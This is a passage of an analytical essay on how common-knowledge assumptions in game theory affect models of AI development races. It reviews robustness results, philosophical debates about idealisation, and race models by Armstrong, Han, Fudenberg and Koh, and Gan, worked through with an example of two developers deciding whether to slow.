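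*Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* discusses a related objection to relying on private estimates, which is that people often create public information as they interact. For example, market prices can reveal what traders privately know. If developers' share prices or published test results reveal private estimates of the value of slowing, better private research could also improve public information, and the common-knowledge model might be the more accurate one.

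### When the modeller doesn't know who knows what

In these examples, the modeller knows exactly how the developers get their information. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, ask what a modeller can predict without knowing this. Suppose the payoffs in the model are very likely to be correct, but the players might have any kind of information about the unlikely cases in which the payoffs are wrong. An equilibrium of the model is robust if every such situation has an equilibrium in which the players almost always behave nearly as they do in the original one.

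Kajii and Morris prove that an equilibrium is robust if the probabilities at which each player's action becomes best add up to less than 1. Racing meets this condition in the two-developer game, because a developer does best to race if it gives its rival at least a 1/3 chance of racing, and 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. For slowing, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3. A sum above 1 does not by itself prove that slowing isn't robust, but in almost every game with two players, two actions each and two equilibria without randomising, only the risk-dominant equilibrium is robust, and here that is racing. In the earlier example, a chain of confirmations made both developers race even though they were 99% sure that slowing could be worthwhile.

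The proof gives a lower bound on the probability that it is common p-belief that the model's payoffs are correct. If the players start from the same probabilities and the payoffs are wrong with probability δ, the bound is 1 − δ(1 − p)/(1 − 2p) for any p below 1/2. For racing, p is 1/3, so the bound is 1 − 2δ. With a 1% chance of error, there is an equilibrium in which both developers race at least 98% of the time, whatever information they have. The bound becomes useless as p approaches 1/2.

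A change in the payoffs can make slowing robust instead. Suppose a developer that races against a slower rival pays a fine of 2. Slowing is then worthwhile if the rival has at least a 2/5 chance of slowing. Because 2/5 + 2/5 is below 1, a 1% chance that the payoffs are wrong still leaves an equilibrium in which both slow at least 97% of the time. Any fine above 1 would bring that threshold below 1/2.

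The robustness test matters to a modeller who doesn't know whether the developers have a regulator's notice, a chain of messages or something else. It doesn't predict which equilibrium they will play. When they have a notice, they can both slow in equilibrium, even without a fine. Some games have no robust equilibrium. In a three-player example from Kajii and Morris, the only equilibrium is strict but not robust, so a modeller who adds a third developer can't assume that a unique equilibrium is robust.

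### Can a small change in beliefs select any action?

Weinstein and Yildiz (2007) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*. They suppose that a modeller can learn the players' beliefs only approximately and only up to some finite order. However high that order is, for any action that is rationalisable in the model, there are other beliefs that fit everything the modeller has learned and make that action the only rationalisable one. It remains the only one if those beliefs change slightly.

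The mail game is one example, and the action it selects is racing. Weinstein and Yildiz's example, adapted to the two-developer game, gives the opposite result. Suppose t is equally likely to be 1 or 4, and only Alder finds out which. If t is 4, slowing is best whatever the rival does. If t is 1, the computers start exchanging confirmations, but now each message has a 60% chance of failing.

If t is 4, Alder slows. If Birch has heard nothing, there is a 5/8 chance that t is 4 and Alder is slowing. Even if Alder would race when t is 1, Birch expects 4 × 5/8 − 2 × 3/8 = 1.75 from slowing, so Birch slows. If t is 1 and Alder has had no reply to its first message, there is a 5/7 chance that the message failed and Birch is slowing. Alder then expects at least 3 × 5/7 − 2 = 1/7 from slowing, so it slows. The same argument applies after any number of messages.

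A modeller who learns that the developers know to order 17 that t is 1 therefore can't tell whether they will slow or race. Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that the only predictions that survive every small error about beliefs are those that hold for all rationalisable actions. That leaves no prediction for the two-developer game, even if the modeller has a theory of which equilibrium players choose, such as that they choose the one that is better for everyone.

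This seems to contradict Kajii and Morris, who find racing robust. But they require the model's payoffs to have a high probability from the start, and in the example t = 1 begins with a probability of only 1/2. If t = 4 began with a probability of 1%, Birch, having heard nothing, would still think t = 4 less than 2% likely, and the argument for slowing would never start. Weinstein and Yildiz reply that many situations have no real starting point at which everyone shares the same probabilities, so only the players' current beliefs matter. That describes rival developers fairly well, since they have different histories.

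A more serious objection concerns what counts as a small change. On Weinstein and Yildiz's definition, two sets of beliefs are close if they nearly agree up to some high order, even if they differ completely at every order after that, which is where the mail game differs from common knowledge. Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2006), in *Topologies on types*, instead count beliefs as close only if they lead to similar behaviour. By this standard, developers who have exchanged seventeen confirmations are not close to common knowledge. Chen, Di Tillio and colleagues (2016), in *Characterizing the Strategic Impact of Misspecified Beliefs*, work out what this standard requires of the beliefs themselves, so that a modeller can check it without first solving the game.

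Weinstein and Yildiz defend their definition by arguing that nobody can observe the tail of the belief hierarchy, and that the players themselves have probably not worked out their beliefs that far. This is convincing when a modeller knows only that two developers have exchanged assurances, but less so when there has been a public announcement. In that case, if anyone who notices the announcement is 95% sure the other has noticed it too, this is enough to set a lower limit on their confidence at every order.

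The theorem also assumes that for each action, some possible payoffs would make it the best choice whatever the others do. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, observes that this amounts to dropping all common knowledge about payoffs, which is often too demanding a test. Suppose the developers have common knowledge only that t is between 0 and 3. Then it is always an equilibrium for both to race whatever they learn, and also for both to slow, so no change in their beliefs within those limits can rule out either action. The argument from private estimates can't rule out either action here, because it starts from the possibility that t is below 0 or above 3.

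### What a modeller can check

In the two-developer game, the prediction that both developers slow holds only if a developer that has received the news thinks it at least 2/3 likely that its rival has also received it and will act on it. How often the news gets through matters less. Suppose both developers rely on the same news service, which misses 40% of announcements. A developer that sees an announcement is certain that the other has seen it too, so both can slow. If each instead relied on its own service with the same failure rate, a developer that saw an announcement would expect a payoff of 3 × 0.6 − 2 = −0.2 from slowing, and would race.

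If the modeller can't find out how information reaches the developers, the risk-dominant outcome is the safer prediction. Predicting joint slowing at t = 1 then depends on an unjustified assumption about information. That prediction has much better support at t = 2, or with a large enough fine, because slowing would be best even against a rival as likely to race as to slow. If the developers' main source of information about t is public, treating t as common knowledge may be a reasonable simplification even when nobody knows its exact value.

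Some predictions require only a few orders of belief, for example when Birch has made an irrevocable pledge. More generally, Weinstein and Yildiz note that the actions left after k rounds of ruling out bad choices depend only on the first k orders of belief about the payoffs. If two rounds are enough to reach a prediction, a modeller can therefore ignore beliefs about the payoffs beyond the second order, provided the players believe in each other's rationality to the depth those rounds require.

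A developer's beliefs about its rival don't matter when one action is dominant, or best whatever the rival does, as racing is in the Prisoner's Dilemma version of the game. The prediction is then the same whether the model assumes common knowledge or only that each developer is rational and knows its own payoffs.

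## Is common knowledge a simplification like the frictionless plane?

In 2000 the philosopher Timothy Williamson called common knowledge "a convenient idealization, like a frictionless plane". *Who's afraid of common knowledge?* (Sbardolini 2024) describes this view as widely shared and argues against it. If the comparison holds, a modeller may be able to trust predictions about developers such as Alder and Birch even if they lack common knowledge, just as physicists trust predictions about frictionless planes even though every real surface has friction.

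### Frictionless planes and point masses

The frictionless plane is a Galilean idealisation, a false assumption that simplifies the mathematics while leaving the theory approximately true. Suppose a puck slides across a flat surface at 10 metres per second. Without friction, it would keep that speed forever. With friction, its speed after one second would be about 9 metres per second if the coefficient of friction were 0.1, 9.9 if it were 0.01, and 9.99 if it were 0.001. The frictionless prediction improves as friction falls, and a physicist who wants a more exact answer can add friction back.

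Lederman compares common knowledge of rationality to treating the Earth as a point mass, which is slightly different because the Earth is nothing like a point. But a perfectly round planet with evenly spread mass attracts everything outside it exactly as a point at its centre would, so treating it as a point gives the right orbits. Lederman thinks that models with common knowledge of rationality also match more realistic models under certain conditions, but not in the mail game. This fits with the suggestion in *Uncommon Knowledge* that people never have even approximate common knowledge, since an assumption can give accurate predictions without being nearly true.

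Lederman also warns against reading too much into accurate predictions. If a model that assumes common knowledge correctly predicts that Alder and Birch both slow, it doesn't follow that they had common knowledge, or that they needed it to do so. Similarly, calculations that treat a bridge as a point mass can be accurate even though the bridge takes up space.

### A jump at infinity

Sbardolini accepts that ordinary people never have common knowledge, but doesn't want economists and linguists to give up models that assume it. On this view, the models describe ideally rational people, who do have common knowledge of whatever is public among them. They are very different from us, since they are always sure how something public looks to the others and never openly disagree.

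If common knowledge were a Galilean idealisation, people would behave more like people with common knowledge as they gained orders of mutual knowledge. Sbardolini points out that this doesn't happen in the mail game. Alder and Birch both race after any finite number of confirmations, but with common knowledge they could both slow.

Sbardolini therefore prefers a comparison with boiling water. Boiling is a phase transition, a sudden change from one state of matter to another. Physicists often explain such changes with a model that contains infinitely many molecules, because only an infinite system has a perfectly sharp transition. The assumption is false, but it leads to an accurate description of boiling, which depends on temperature and pressure, not on the exact number of molecules in the kettle. Similarly, Sbardolini thinks an explanation of coordination shouldn't depend on exactly how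 many orders of knowledge people have, and assuming common knowledge removes the need to specify that number.

The comparison with boiling is weaker than it looks. A litre of water has about 3 × 10²⁵ molecules, and it boils much as the infinite model predicts. As Sbardolini acknowledges, some philosophers of physics argue that a finite model can approximate the jump at the boiling point with a very steep curve. The mail game has no such curve, because the developers race at every finite order of mutual knowledge.

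The comparison with the frictionless plane works only if people with finitely many orders of knowledge behave as the common-knowledge model predicts. Inexperienced players of the mail game do, since they coordinate after a few messages, but they stop doing so with practice. Sbardolini regards the experimental evidence as inconclusive and relies only on the gap between models with common knowledge and models with finitely many orders of knowledge. That gap doesn't show which kind of model describes people better.

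### Two ways of getting close

The jump also depends on how a modeller measures closeness to common knowledge. The table compares the chain of confirmations with a regulator's notice that each developer independently sees with probability p. It lists a developer's expected payoff in the better equilibrium, given that slowing can be worthwhile and, in the notice case, that the developer has seen the notice.

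| Orders of mutual knowledge from confirmations | Expected payoff | Common p-belief from a notice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | p = 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 17 | 0 | p = 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0 | p = 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Common knowledge | 1 | Common knowledge | 1 |

With the notice, the payoff from slowing is 3p − 2, which rises smoothly to 1 as p approaches 1, just as the puck's speed after one second approaches 10 as friction falls. Extra confirmations don't have this effect because they never make a developer confident enough that its rival will slow.

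There is still a threshold at p = 2/3, below which a developer will race, but friction has thresholds too. A block at rest on a slope with a gradient of 0.2 stays where it is if the coefficient of friction is 0.3, although the frictionless model predicts that it will slide. A modeller of Alder and Birch has to check that p is high enough, just as a physicist has to check that friction is low enough before using the frictionless model.

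Sbardolini grants that common p-belief approximates common knowledge and is often just as good in practice, but argues that it leaves some sceptical arguments unanswered. One of them uses Aumann's agreement theorem, which has a version for common p-belief. Monderer and Samet proved that if two people share a prior and their current probabilities for an event are common p-belief, those probabilities can differ by at most 2(1 − p), which is 0.1 when p is 0.95. This may trouble anyone who thinks that rational people can openly disagree by more than that, but it doesn't support the claim about a jump, because the permitted disagreement shrinks smoothly to zero as p approaches 1.

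The mast argument is a more serious problem, because it suggests that people may not have common p-belief either. Whether it succeeds depends on what they thought possible beforehand. Suppose Alder and Birch each estimate a data centre's power use from their own satellite images. If every figure seemed equally likely in advance, they never have common p-belief that power use exceeds 100 megawatts for any p above 1/2, just as with private estimates of t. But suppose both take for granted that the data centre uses either 50 or 300 megawatts, and their estimates are accurate to within a few per cent. A developer whose estimate is above 200 is then almost certain that its rival's is too, so when both estimates are above 200, they have common p-belief that power use exceeds 100 megawatts, with p close to 1.

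Even with p close to 1, the jump doesn't always disappear, as Morris and Shin's example of two generals meeting on a street shows.

Williamson's comparison therefore suits a reliable public notice in the two-developer game, but not a long exchange of assurances. Lederman's position is easier to defend, because it claims accuracy only under certain conditions, and the results about common p-belief identify some of those conditions. Sbardolini is right that many orders of mutual knowledge may not approximate common knowledge. Sbardolini also concludes that theorising about people with common knowledge doesn't lead to predictions about us, but a jump in some games doesn't establish that.

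### Modest modelling

The philosopher Dan Greco defends common-knowledge models in a different way. In *Idealization in epistemology* (2023), he argues that all talk of knowledge and belief simplifies what it describes, so a critic can't object to a model just because it is idealised, but has to offer a better one. Greco contrasts ambitious modellers, who hope for a single accurate theory of a whole subject, with modest modellers, who accept a collection of partial models and use good judgement to choose between them.

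A modest modeller builds a model for a particular problem. *Daniel Greco's Idealization in Epistemology* (Roussos, 2024) quotes Greco's remark that the modeller gets into trouble only by claiming that the model also captures "arbitrary elaborations of that problem". Suppose a modeller assumes common knowledge to study what Alder and Birch do after a public announcement. If a critic replaces the announcement with a chain of unreliable messages, the prediction fails, but the critic has changed the problem. This defence seems fair if real developers rely on something like an announcement, but not if they rely on a chain of messages, because the critic is then describing the problem they actually face.

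An obvious candidate for a better model is one where knowledge stops at some finite order. According to Thorstad's *Idealization in epistemology*, a review of Greco's book, Greco replies that this makes an agent's state of mind more complex on at least one common measure. Counting states shows roughly why. A modeller can represent a pledge that is common knowledge with a single state, in which there is a pledge and nobody is unsure of anything. If mutual knowledge holds up to order n and then fails, the model needs a chain of n + 1 links to a state without a pledge, and so at least n + 2 states. The table for the leaked pledge needed four states to reach order 2, and order 17 would need nineteen.

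A simpler model is not always more accurate, though. To predict the choices of people like those in Kneeland's ring games, a modeller may need to assume that they stop reasoning early, even if this complicates the model.

### Criticisms of Greco

Roussos complains that Greco says surprisingly little about what idealisation is and sometimes confuses two meanings of "ideal". An ideal agent reasons as well as anyone could, whereas an idealised model simplifies or distorts what it represents. A model can represent real people as perfectly consistent without implying anything about how they ought to think.

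Alder could reason perfectly and still not know what Birch has read, so it is misleading for a modeller to say that "ideal" developers would have common knowledge. The word suggests that real developers lack it because they reason badly. Sbardolini's description of ideally rational people has the same problem. It begins with ordinary standards of rationality, such as consistent preferences, but ends with people who also know how things appear to each other, which they could not learn by good reasoning alone.

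Roussos also thinks that Greco sometimes conflates critics who want a single theory of everything in the field with critics who only want to study the imperfections that standard models leave out. A researcher can study what happens when developers misjudge each other without being overambitious, but needs a model that allows such misjudgments.

Thorstad mainly worries that Greco's view of models turns into a form of anti-realism, on which there may be no fact about what someone believes apart from the models people find useful. Greco discusses an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who once believed that a certain street ran east–west, that a nearby railway ran north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Many philosophers would say that Lewis had conflicting beliefs in separate compartments. Greco instead attributes a single consistent set of beliefs to Lewis, but which set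 depends on what the modeller wants to explain. Thorstad replies that this doesn't follow from the sensible advice to use different models for different purposes, and that it could mean denying well-supported findings about people's inconsistent beliefs.

Suppose one modeller treats the regulator's notice as common knowledge, while another treats Birch as only 60% confident that Alder has seen it. If there is a fact about Birch's confidence, the two models can't both be right about whether Birch has reason to slow. A modeller who wants to predict Birch's choice should then look for evidence, such as whether Birch's board asked for confirmation that Alder had seen the notice. Thorstad thinks Greco's advice about choosing models can be separated from the anti-realism, so a modest modeller can treat Birch's confidence as a factual question.

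### What a modeller may claim

These views differ on whether a model that assumes common knowledge can be used to forecast what real developers will probably do. Williamson's comparison suggests that it can, with a small error. On Lederman's view, a modeller first has to show that a more realistic model would give the same answer. A modest modeller would say that this depends on whether the model suits the case. Sbardolini would not allow a forecast at all. Even when p is 0.95, forecasting that Alder and Birch will both slow requires evidence that each expects the other to slow, because both racing is also an equilibrium.

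Sbardolini thinks such models are better suited to explaining how coordination is possible. The example is Lewis's reply to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who had argued that language can't rest on convention because people would already need a language to agree on a convention. Lewis described how people could settle on one without explicit agreement, by relying on something like common knowledge. This showed that language could be conventional, but not that real languages began that way or that common knowledge is necessary.

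Similarly, if someone argued that rational rivals can never both slow without an outside enforcer, the two-developer game with common knowledge would be a counterexample. But on Sbardolini's view, the game is about agents very different from Alder and Birch, so a critic could accept the counterexample and still doubt that real companies could do the same. The model with the regulator's notice is a stronger proof of possibility because it assumes less. In that model, both developers can slow in equilibrium even when each has a 5% chance of missing the news.

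Modellers can also compare policies. Greco gives the example of governments that sell rights to broadcast frequencies. They must decide, for instance, whether bidders should see each other's bids and whether the winner should pay the highest bid or the second highest. A government can't hold hundreds of real auctions to test the designs, so it hires economists to compare them in game-theoretic models. The comparison can be useful even if every forecast is somewhat wrong, as long as the errors don't favour one design over another.

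But assuming common knowledge can bias a comparison. Suppose a government is considering a fine of 2 for racing against a rival that has slowed. In the two-developer game with common knowledge, both slowing and both racing are equilibria with or without the fine. A modeller who assumes developers choose the better equilibrium would conclude that the fine has no effect. But if each developer instead has only a very accurate private estimate of t, the benefit from joint slowing, the fine lowers the value of t above which both slow from 1.5 to 0.5. At t = 1, the fine therefore changes the prediction from both racing to both slowing.

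The fine is easier to assess in the Prisoner's Dilemma version, where it restores the payoffs of the two-developer game. There the model correctly represents an obstacle that the fine removes, but it doesn't show that the developers will be confident enough in each other to slow down.

The bias is worst when the policies affect what the developers know. Suppose the government must choose between publishing a notice and setting up a hotline that automatically exchanges confirmations. A modeler who assumed common knowledge after either one would rate them equally, even though only the notice would enable both developers to slow down.

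## What do models of AI races take to be commonly known, and does the result depend on it?

Some papers on AI races relax their own common-knowledge assumptions and examine how this affects their results. For the other papers, the model's equations often show what would change.

### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 after a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams, so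 at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the first version of the model, the teams know nobody's capability. In the second, each team knows only its own, and in the third, they know everyone's. Armstrong and colleagues find that the first version is always the safest, which they call the curse of too much information. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, their formulas give a chance of disaster of 0 when the teams know nobody's capability, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when they know everyone's.

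The third version is dangerous when the teams are close in capability. At an enmity of 1, a team that is about to lose is no worse off if it abandons safety, so the leader has to stay ahead of a rival with a safety level of 0, and its own safety level can't exceed its lead. In the second version, weak teams take the most risk, but a weak team wins only if every team is weak. The second version can still be more dangerous than the third when enmity is low and capability matters little. If enmity and the maximum capability are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% when each of two teams knows only its own capability and 67% when each knows both.

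In every version, the teams have common knowledge of the enmity, the range of capabilities, the scoring rule and who knows whose capability. The third version also makes the capabilities themselves common knowledge, which is a much stronger assumption than each team knowing them. Suppose Alder's capability is 1.8 and Birch's is 1.5, the enmity is 1 and the maximum capability is 2. If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that capability, so Alder wins with a safety level of 0.9 and a 10% chance of disaster. If the capabilities are common knowledge, Alder wins with a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster.

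The equations of Armstrong and colleagues can also be applied to a case they don't consider, in which each team secretly learns the other's capability and assumes the other has learned nothing. Alder expects Birch to choose a safety level of 0.75 and score 0.75. Alder therefore chooses complete safety, expecting its own score of 0.8 to win. Birch expects Alder to score 0.9, so it cuts its safety level to just under 0.6 and scores just over 0.9. Birch wins, with a chance of disaster of slightly more than 40%. Mutual knowledge of order 1 therefore leads to a different risk and a different winner from either version.

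The curse of too much information also depends on an assumption unrelated to knowledge, that the slightest lead guarantees victory. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) instead assume that a state's chance of winning rises with its lead, at a rate that depends on the race's "decisiveness". By their formula, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52.5% chance of victory when decisiveness is 1 and a 99.3% chance when it is 50. They find that making capabilities public reduces risk unless the race is highly decisive. States compete less when they discover they are far apart and cut safety when they discover they are close, but the second effect outweighs the first only when small leads matter a lot.

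Emery-Xu and colleagues criticise some other race models for treating capabilities as common knowledge, since the Manhattan Project and the Soviet biological weapons programme were highly secret. They quote Einstein as later saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail to build one. But in their own model, the states have common knowledge of the true range of capabilities and of how decisive the race is. The model therefore doesn't cover a race in which one side systematically overestimates the other.

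### Do companies that imitate each other need common knowledge?

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) study companies that don't reason about each other. Pairs of companies race for a large prize over about 100 rounds. A safe company pays a cost in each round and moves at speed 1. In the main examples, an unsafe company pays nothing and moves at speed 1.5. An unsafe company may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

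Before the race, each company can offer to commit to safety. The commitment binds only if both accept. If one of them then works unsafely, the other company or an outside institution can punish it by slowing it down. Nobody punishes a company that openly refuses to commit.

At these speeds, unsafe work is better for everyone when the risk of disaster is below about 33%. Between 33% and 78%, the companies would do better if all worked safely, but unsafe work tends to spread without commitments or punishment. Above 78%, safe work spreads by itself. Han and colleagues calculate what happens when companies can commit and punish each other. Companies that openly refuse to commit prevail at low risk, those that commit and punish cheats prevail over the lower part of the middle range, and those that work safely without committing prevail at higher risks. Punishing all unsafe work, by contrast, can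 suppress it even where it benefits everyone.

These strategies spread by imitation in a population of 100 companies. From time to time, a company compares its payoff with another's and may copy the other's strategy. If the other earns 2 more, it does so with 88% probability. A company doesn't need to know the payoffs of the game, the risk of disaster or whether anyone is rational. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) makes the same point about evolutionary models in general.

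The model assumes that both companies can tell whether their agreement is in force and whether the other has broken it. Han and colleagues don't relax this assumption, but their payoffs suggest that small errors would do little harm. When the risk is 60%, two safe companies average 51 each per round, before any cost of committing, and two unsafe ones average about 31. Suppose each notice of acceptance has a 10% chance of getting lost, and a company that receives no notice works unsafely. Two companies that want to commit then both work safely in 81% of their races. Even if they earned nothing in the other races, they would average 41, which is still more than a company that refuses to commit would earn. Committing would remain the better choice until about 22% of notices were lost. In the mail game, whose players do reason about each other, a much lower rate of loss is enough to prevent cooperation.

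The model needs a long record of successes and failures, so that companies can see and copy what worked, but it doesn't need common knowledge. A disaster in the model ruins only the company that causes it, so others can learn from it. The model is therefore better evidence about practices that companies repeat, such as testing before each release, than about a single decision to pause or a disaster that nobody survives. Rosenstock thinks a mixture of deliberate strategy and selection describes AI companies best. If so, part of their behaviour still depends on what they believe about each other.

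### Two firms that can stop for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh test the assumption of common knowledge most directly. Each of two firms develops its technology at a constant speed, and a firm that stops can never restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm continues, both risk a disaster that would end all profits. Each sees immediately when the other stops.

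The ceiling that neither firm passes is the point where a firm would stop if its rival's technology were frozen at the same level. Fudenberg and Koh say that their proof relies on common knowledge of rationality, but with two firms it needs much less. If only one firm is still active at the ceiling, it stops because it is rational. If both are active and Alder believes that Birch is rational, Alder expects Birch to stop once Alder does, so Alder does better to stop whatever Birch would otherwise have done. Each firm must be rational and believe that the other is, but higher-order beliefs about rationality make no difference.

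The proof extends to more developers, but each additional developer adds an order of belief. With five developers, the proof would need beliefs of order 4, which is more than most people showed in Kneeland's ring games. A modeller who moves from two developers to five therefore relies much more heavily on common knowledge, even though the theorem looks the same.

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, although equilibria in which both firms stop also survive. In their main numerical example, this happens only when the average delay is more than 15 times the average time a race would last before disaster. The threshold is so high because the firms in the example are patient and value a safe future far more than a race. When detection is fast, the firms may still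 go past the ceiling, because each wants the other to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under some further conditions, the expected overshoot shrinks towards zero as the delay does, so for this result instant observation is a good approximation when the delay is short.

Doubts about rationality can do more damage. Cooperation is easier with Lederman's irrational types, who slow down regardless, and harder with the "crazy" types in *Racing to Ruin*, who never stop. In the same example, with an average delay of 2 units of time and a race that lasts 1 unit on average before disaster, the formulas give three ranges.

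| Chance that the rival is rational | What rational firms do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Always race until disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Either stop at once or race until disaster |
| Above about 17% | May stop at once, and the chance that both race forever has an upper limit |

If the rival has a 50% chance of being rational, the upper limit is about 4%, so the firms in this example can distrust each other a great deal and still be likely to stop.

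Faster detection can keep both firms from stopping. If the chance that the rival is rational is about 8%, the firms can both stop at once in equilibrium when the average detection delay is above about 2.3. When the delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3, each firm would rather continue until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Below about 0.56, it becomes worthwhile for a firm to stop first, so they can coordinate again.

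Even here, the firms have common knowledge of the payoffs, the average delay and the probability that a rival is crazy. Fudenberg and Koh allow the firms to be uncertain about each other's type, but still assume that they know each other's doubts.

### Two firms that can change speed

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that both risk disaster whenever the leader is ahead of safety research. Each firm can choose any speed from 0 to 1 at every moment, so a firm that pauses can start again. Safety research advances at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. Each firm sees its rival's capability, the state of safety research and the whole history of both.

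The main result depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant risk that would make a permanent race, starting level with safety, exactly as valuable to the firms as the actual risk does. In one of the examples, safety research moves at half the maximum speed, and the theorem gives cut-offs of 0.5 and 1. When the effective hazard is below 0.5, it is an equilibrium to race, and the firms can't sustain joint pacing, in which both advance exactly as fast as safety. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. (These equilibria involve strategies that depend only on the current state.)

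Common knowledge matters most when the effective hazard is between 0.5 and 1, because each firm's best choice then depends on what it expects of the other, as in the two-developer game. Below 0.5, a firm that races gets more than joint pacing would give it, whatever its rival does. Above 1, a leader gains by pacing for a while even against a rival that always races. At 0.9, a leader whose rival always races gets 0.3448 by racing too and 0.3396 by pacing until the rival catches up, so it prefers to race, although pacing would reduce its payoff by only about 1.5%.

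Fudenberg and Koh find that when each firm's newest models stay hidden until deployment, the firms can still sustain pacing in the middle range if the lag is short, because each will discover and respond to a breach before its rival gains too large a lead. The maximum lag depends on the risk. Suppose the hazard is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety, and measure time in units in which a racing firm would multiply its profits by about 7.4 if its rival stood still. With the other numbers from the example, the maximum lag is about 0.09 when the hazard is 0.6, and 0.61 when it is 0.9. Once the effective hazard reaches 1, pacing is an equilibrium at any lag, because each firm can pace without reacting to its rival. Joint racing also remains an equilibrium at every lag, though under a weaker definition of equilibrium that allows threats a firm would not want to carry out.

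Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example through embedded evaluators from METR, an organisation that assesses AI models. This would help when risk is in the middle range, but not when it is low, because the firms then prefer to race even if they can see everything.

In all these versions, both firms know exactly how far safety research has progressed. Real companies disagree about how safe their models are, and the paper doesn't explore this. The effect of such disagreement would depend on which strategy supports the pacing. Under one that Fudenberg and Koh use, any departure from the agreed path starts a permanent race. If Alder thinks safety research is slightly further along than Birch does, Alder will go slightly faster, and Birch will treat an honest disagreement as a breach. Under another, a firm that is slightly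 ahead keeps pace with safety while its rival catches up. If each firm applied this strategy using its own estimate, the more optimistic one would set the pace for both. The two strategies lead to the same behaviour when the firms agree about safety, so the difference between them doesn't appear in a model where the state of safety is common knowledge. In the middle range, private estimates might also leave only one of the two outcomes, as they do in a global game.

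### Two countries that can cheat in secret

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers an agreement that countries can break secretly. A leader and a follower that is six months behind agree to pause AI development for 36 months. In the main example, each gets 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both advance. If one advances undetected while the other complies, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so without monitoring each country does best to advance secretly, whatever it knows about the other.

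The countries can set up monitoring, which produces truthful public findings about a cheat at an average rate of m per month and lowers each country's payoff by 27m. If a finding arrives in time, the other country restarts development, because racing gives it a payoff of 1 and waiting gives it 0.6. A finding about a cheating follower must arrive before the follower catches up with the paused leader. For a cheating leader, Gan assumes the finding must arrive within 12 months.

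If the monitors catch a cheater, it gets 1 instead of 3.2. Complying is at least as good as risking this only if the rate is at least 0.383 divided by the number of months available to respond. But a country gains only 1.5 from cooperation, so it won't accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if there are at least 6.89 months to respond.

That time shrinks during the pause, because both countries' computing power keeps growing and would make a secret programme faster. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, but after two years it would need only 5.74. The countries can therefore sustain the agreement until month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, they could sustain it until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, they could never start the agreement. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so these dates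 are not forecasts.

In Gan's model, both countries know the payoffs, the rate of monitoring and the time available to respond. They also know that the findings are always true. Gan says that false findings, private monitoring and uncertainty about capabilities would require richer models, but the payoffs in the example give some idea of the effects these would have.

Whether findings are accurate seems to matter more than whether they are public. A country that privately learned its rival had cheated would still do better to restart, whatever the rival knew. Deterrence requires only that a country considering cheating expects its rival to find out often enough.

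How sure each country is that the other will comply matters much more. Gan notes that both prefer the lowest rate of monitoring that deters cheating. At that rate, a country that is certain the other will comply is indifferent between cheating and complying, so with any doubt it would cheat. More monitoring makes complying worthwhile even when a country is less sure of the other. The table gives the figures for the start of the pause, with 12 months to respond.

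| Findings per month | Lowest probability of the rival complying at which it is worth complying | Payoff if both comply, after the cost of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.032 | 100% | 1.64 |
| 0.04 | 64% | 1.42 |
| 0.05 | 43% | 1.15 |

The cheapest agreement therefore works only if each country is certain that the other will comply. The countries can tolerate some doubt if they pay for a higher rate, although Gan points out that mutual advance also remains an equilibrium.

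False alarms would also shorten the agreement. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a false alarm sends both countries back to racing, whether or not one of them is cheating. Each country then gains less from the agreement and will pay for less monitoring, so the time needed to respond rises to about 7.7 months. The agreement still holds, but only until about month 16 instead of month 18.9.

### One disclosure can convey several facts

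Most of these models represent what a rival learns as a single number or event, such as a capability or a stop. Rosenstock objects to this in earlier race models, which treat shared knowledge as an amount. Knowledge consists of evidence and a way of drawing conclusions from it, so different "slices" of what a company knows convey different facts. The same signal can also mean different things to different recipients.

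For example, suppose inspectors report on Alder's paused training run. Birch's board would learn from records of idle chips that Alder has slowed down. If the report included technical results from before the pause, Birch's engineers might also learn which methods work. In Gan's model, the first kind of information counts as monitoring and the second as diffusion, the spread of ideas from leader to follower, and neither affects the other. But diffusion supplies about 81% of the follower's initial progress, and halving it would lengthen the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Inspections that revealed methods as well as compliance could therefore shorten the catch-up time they were meant to protect. Gan acknowledges that the model counts only the resources spent on monitoring and leaves out any harm to security.

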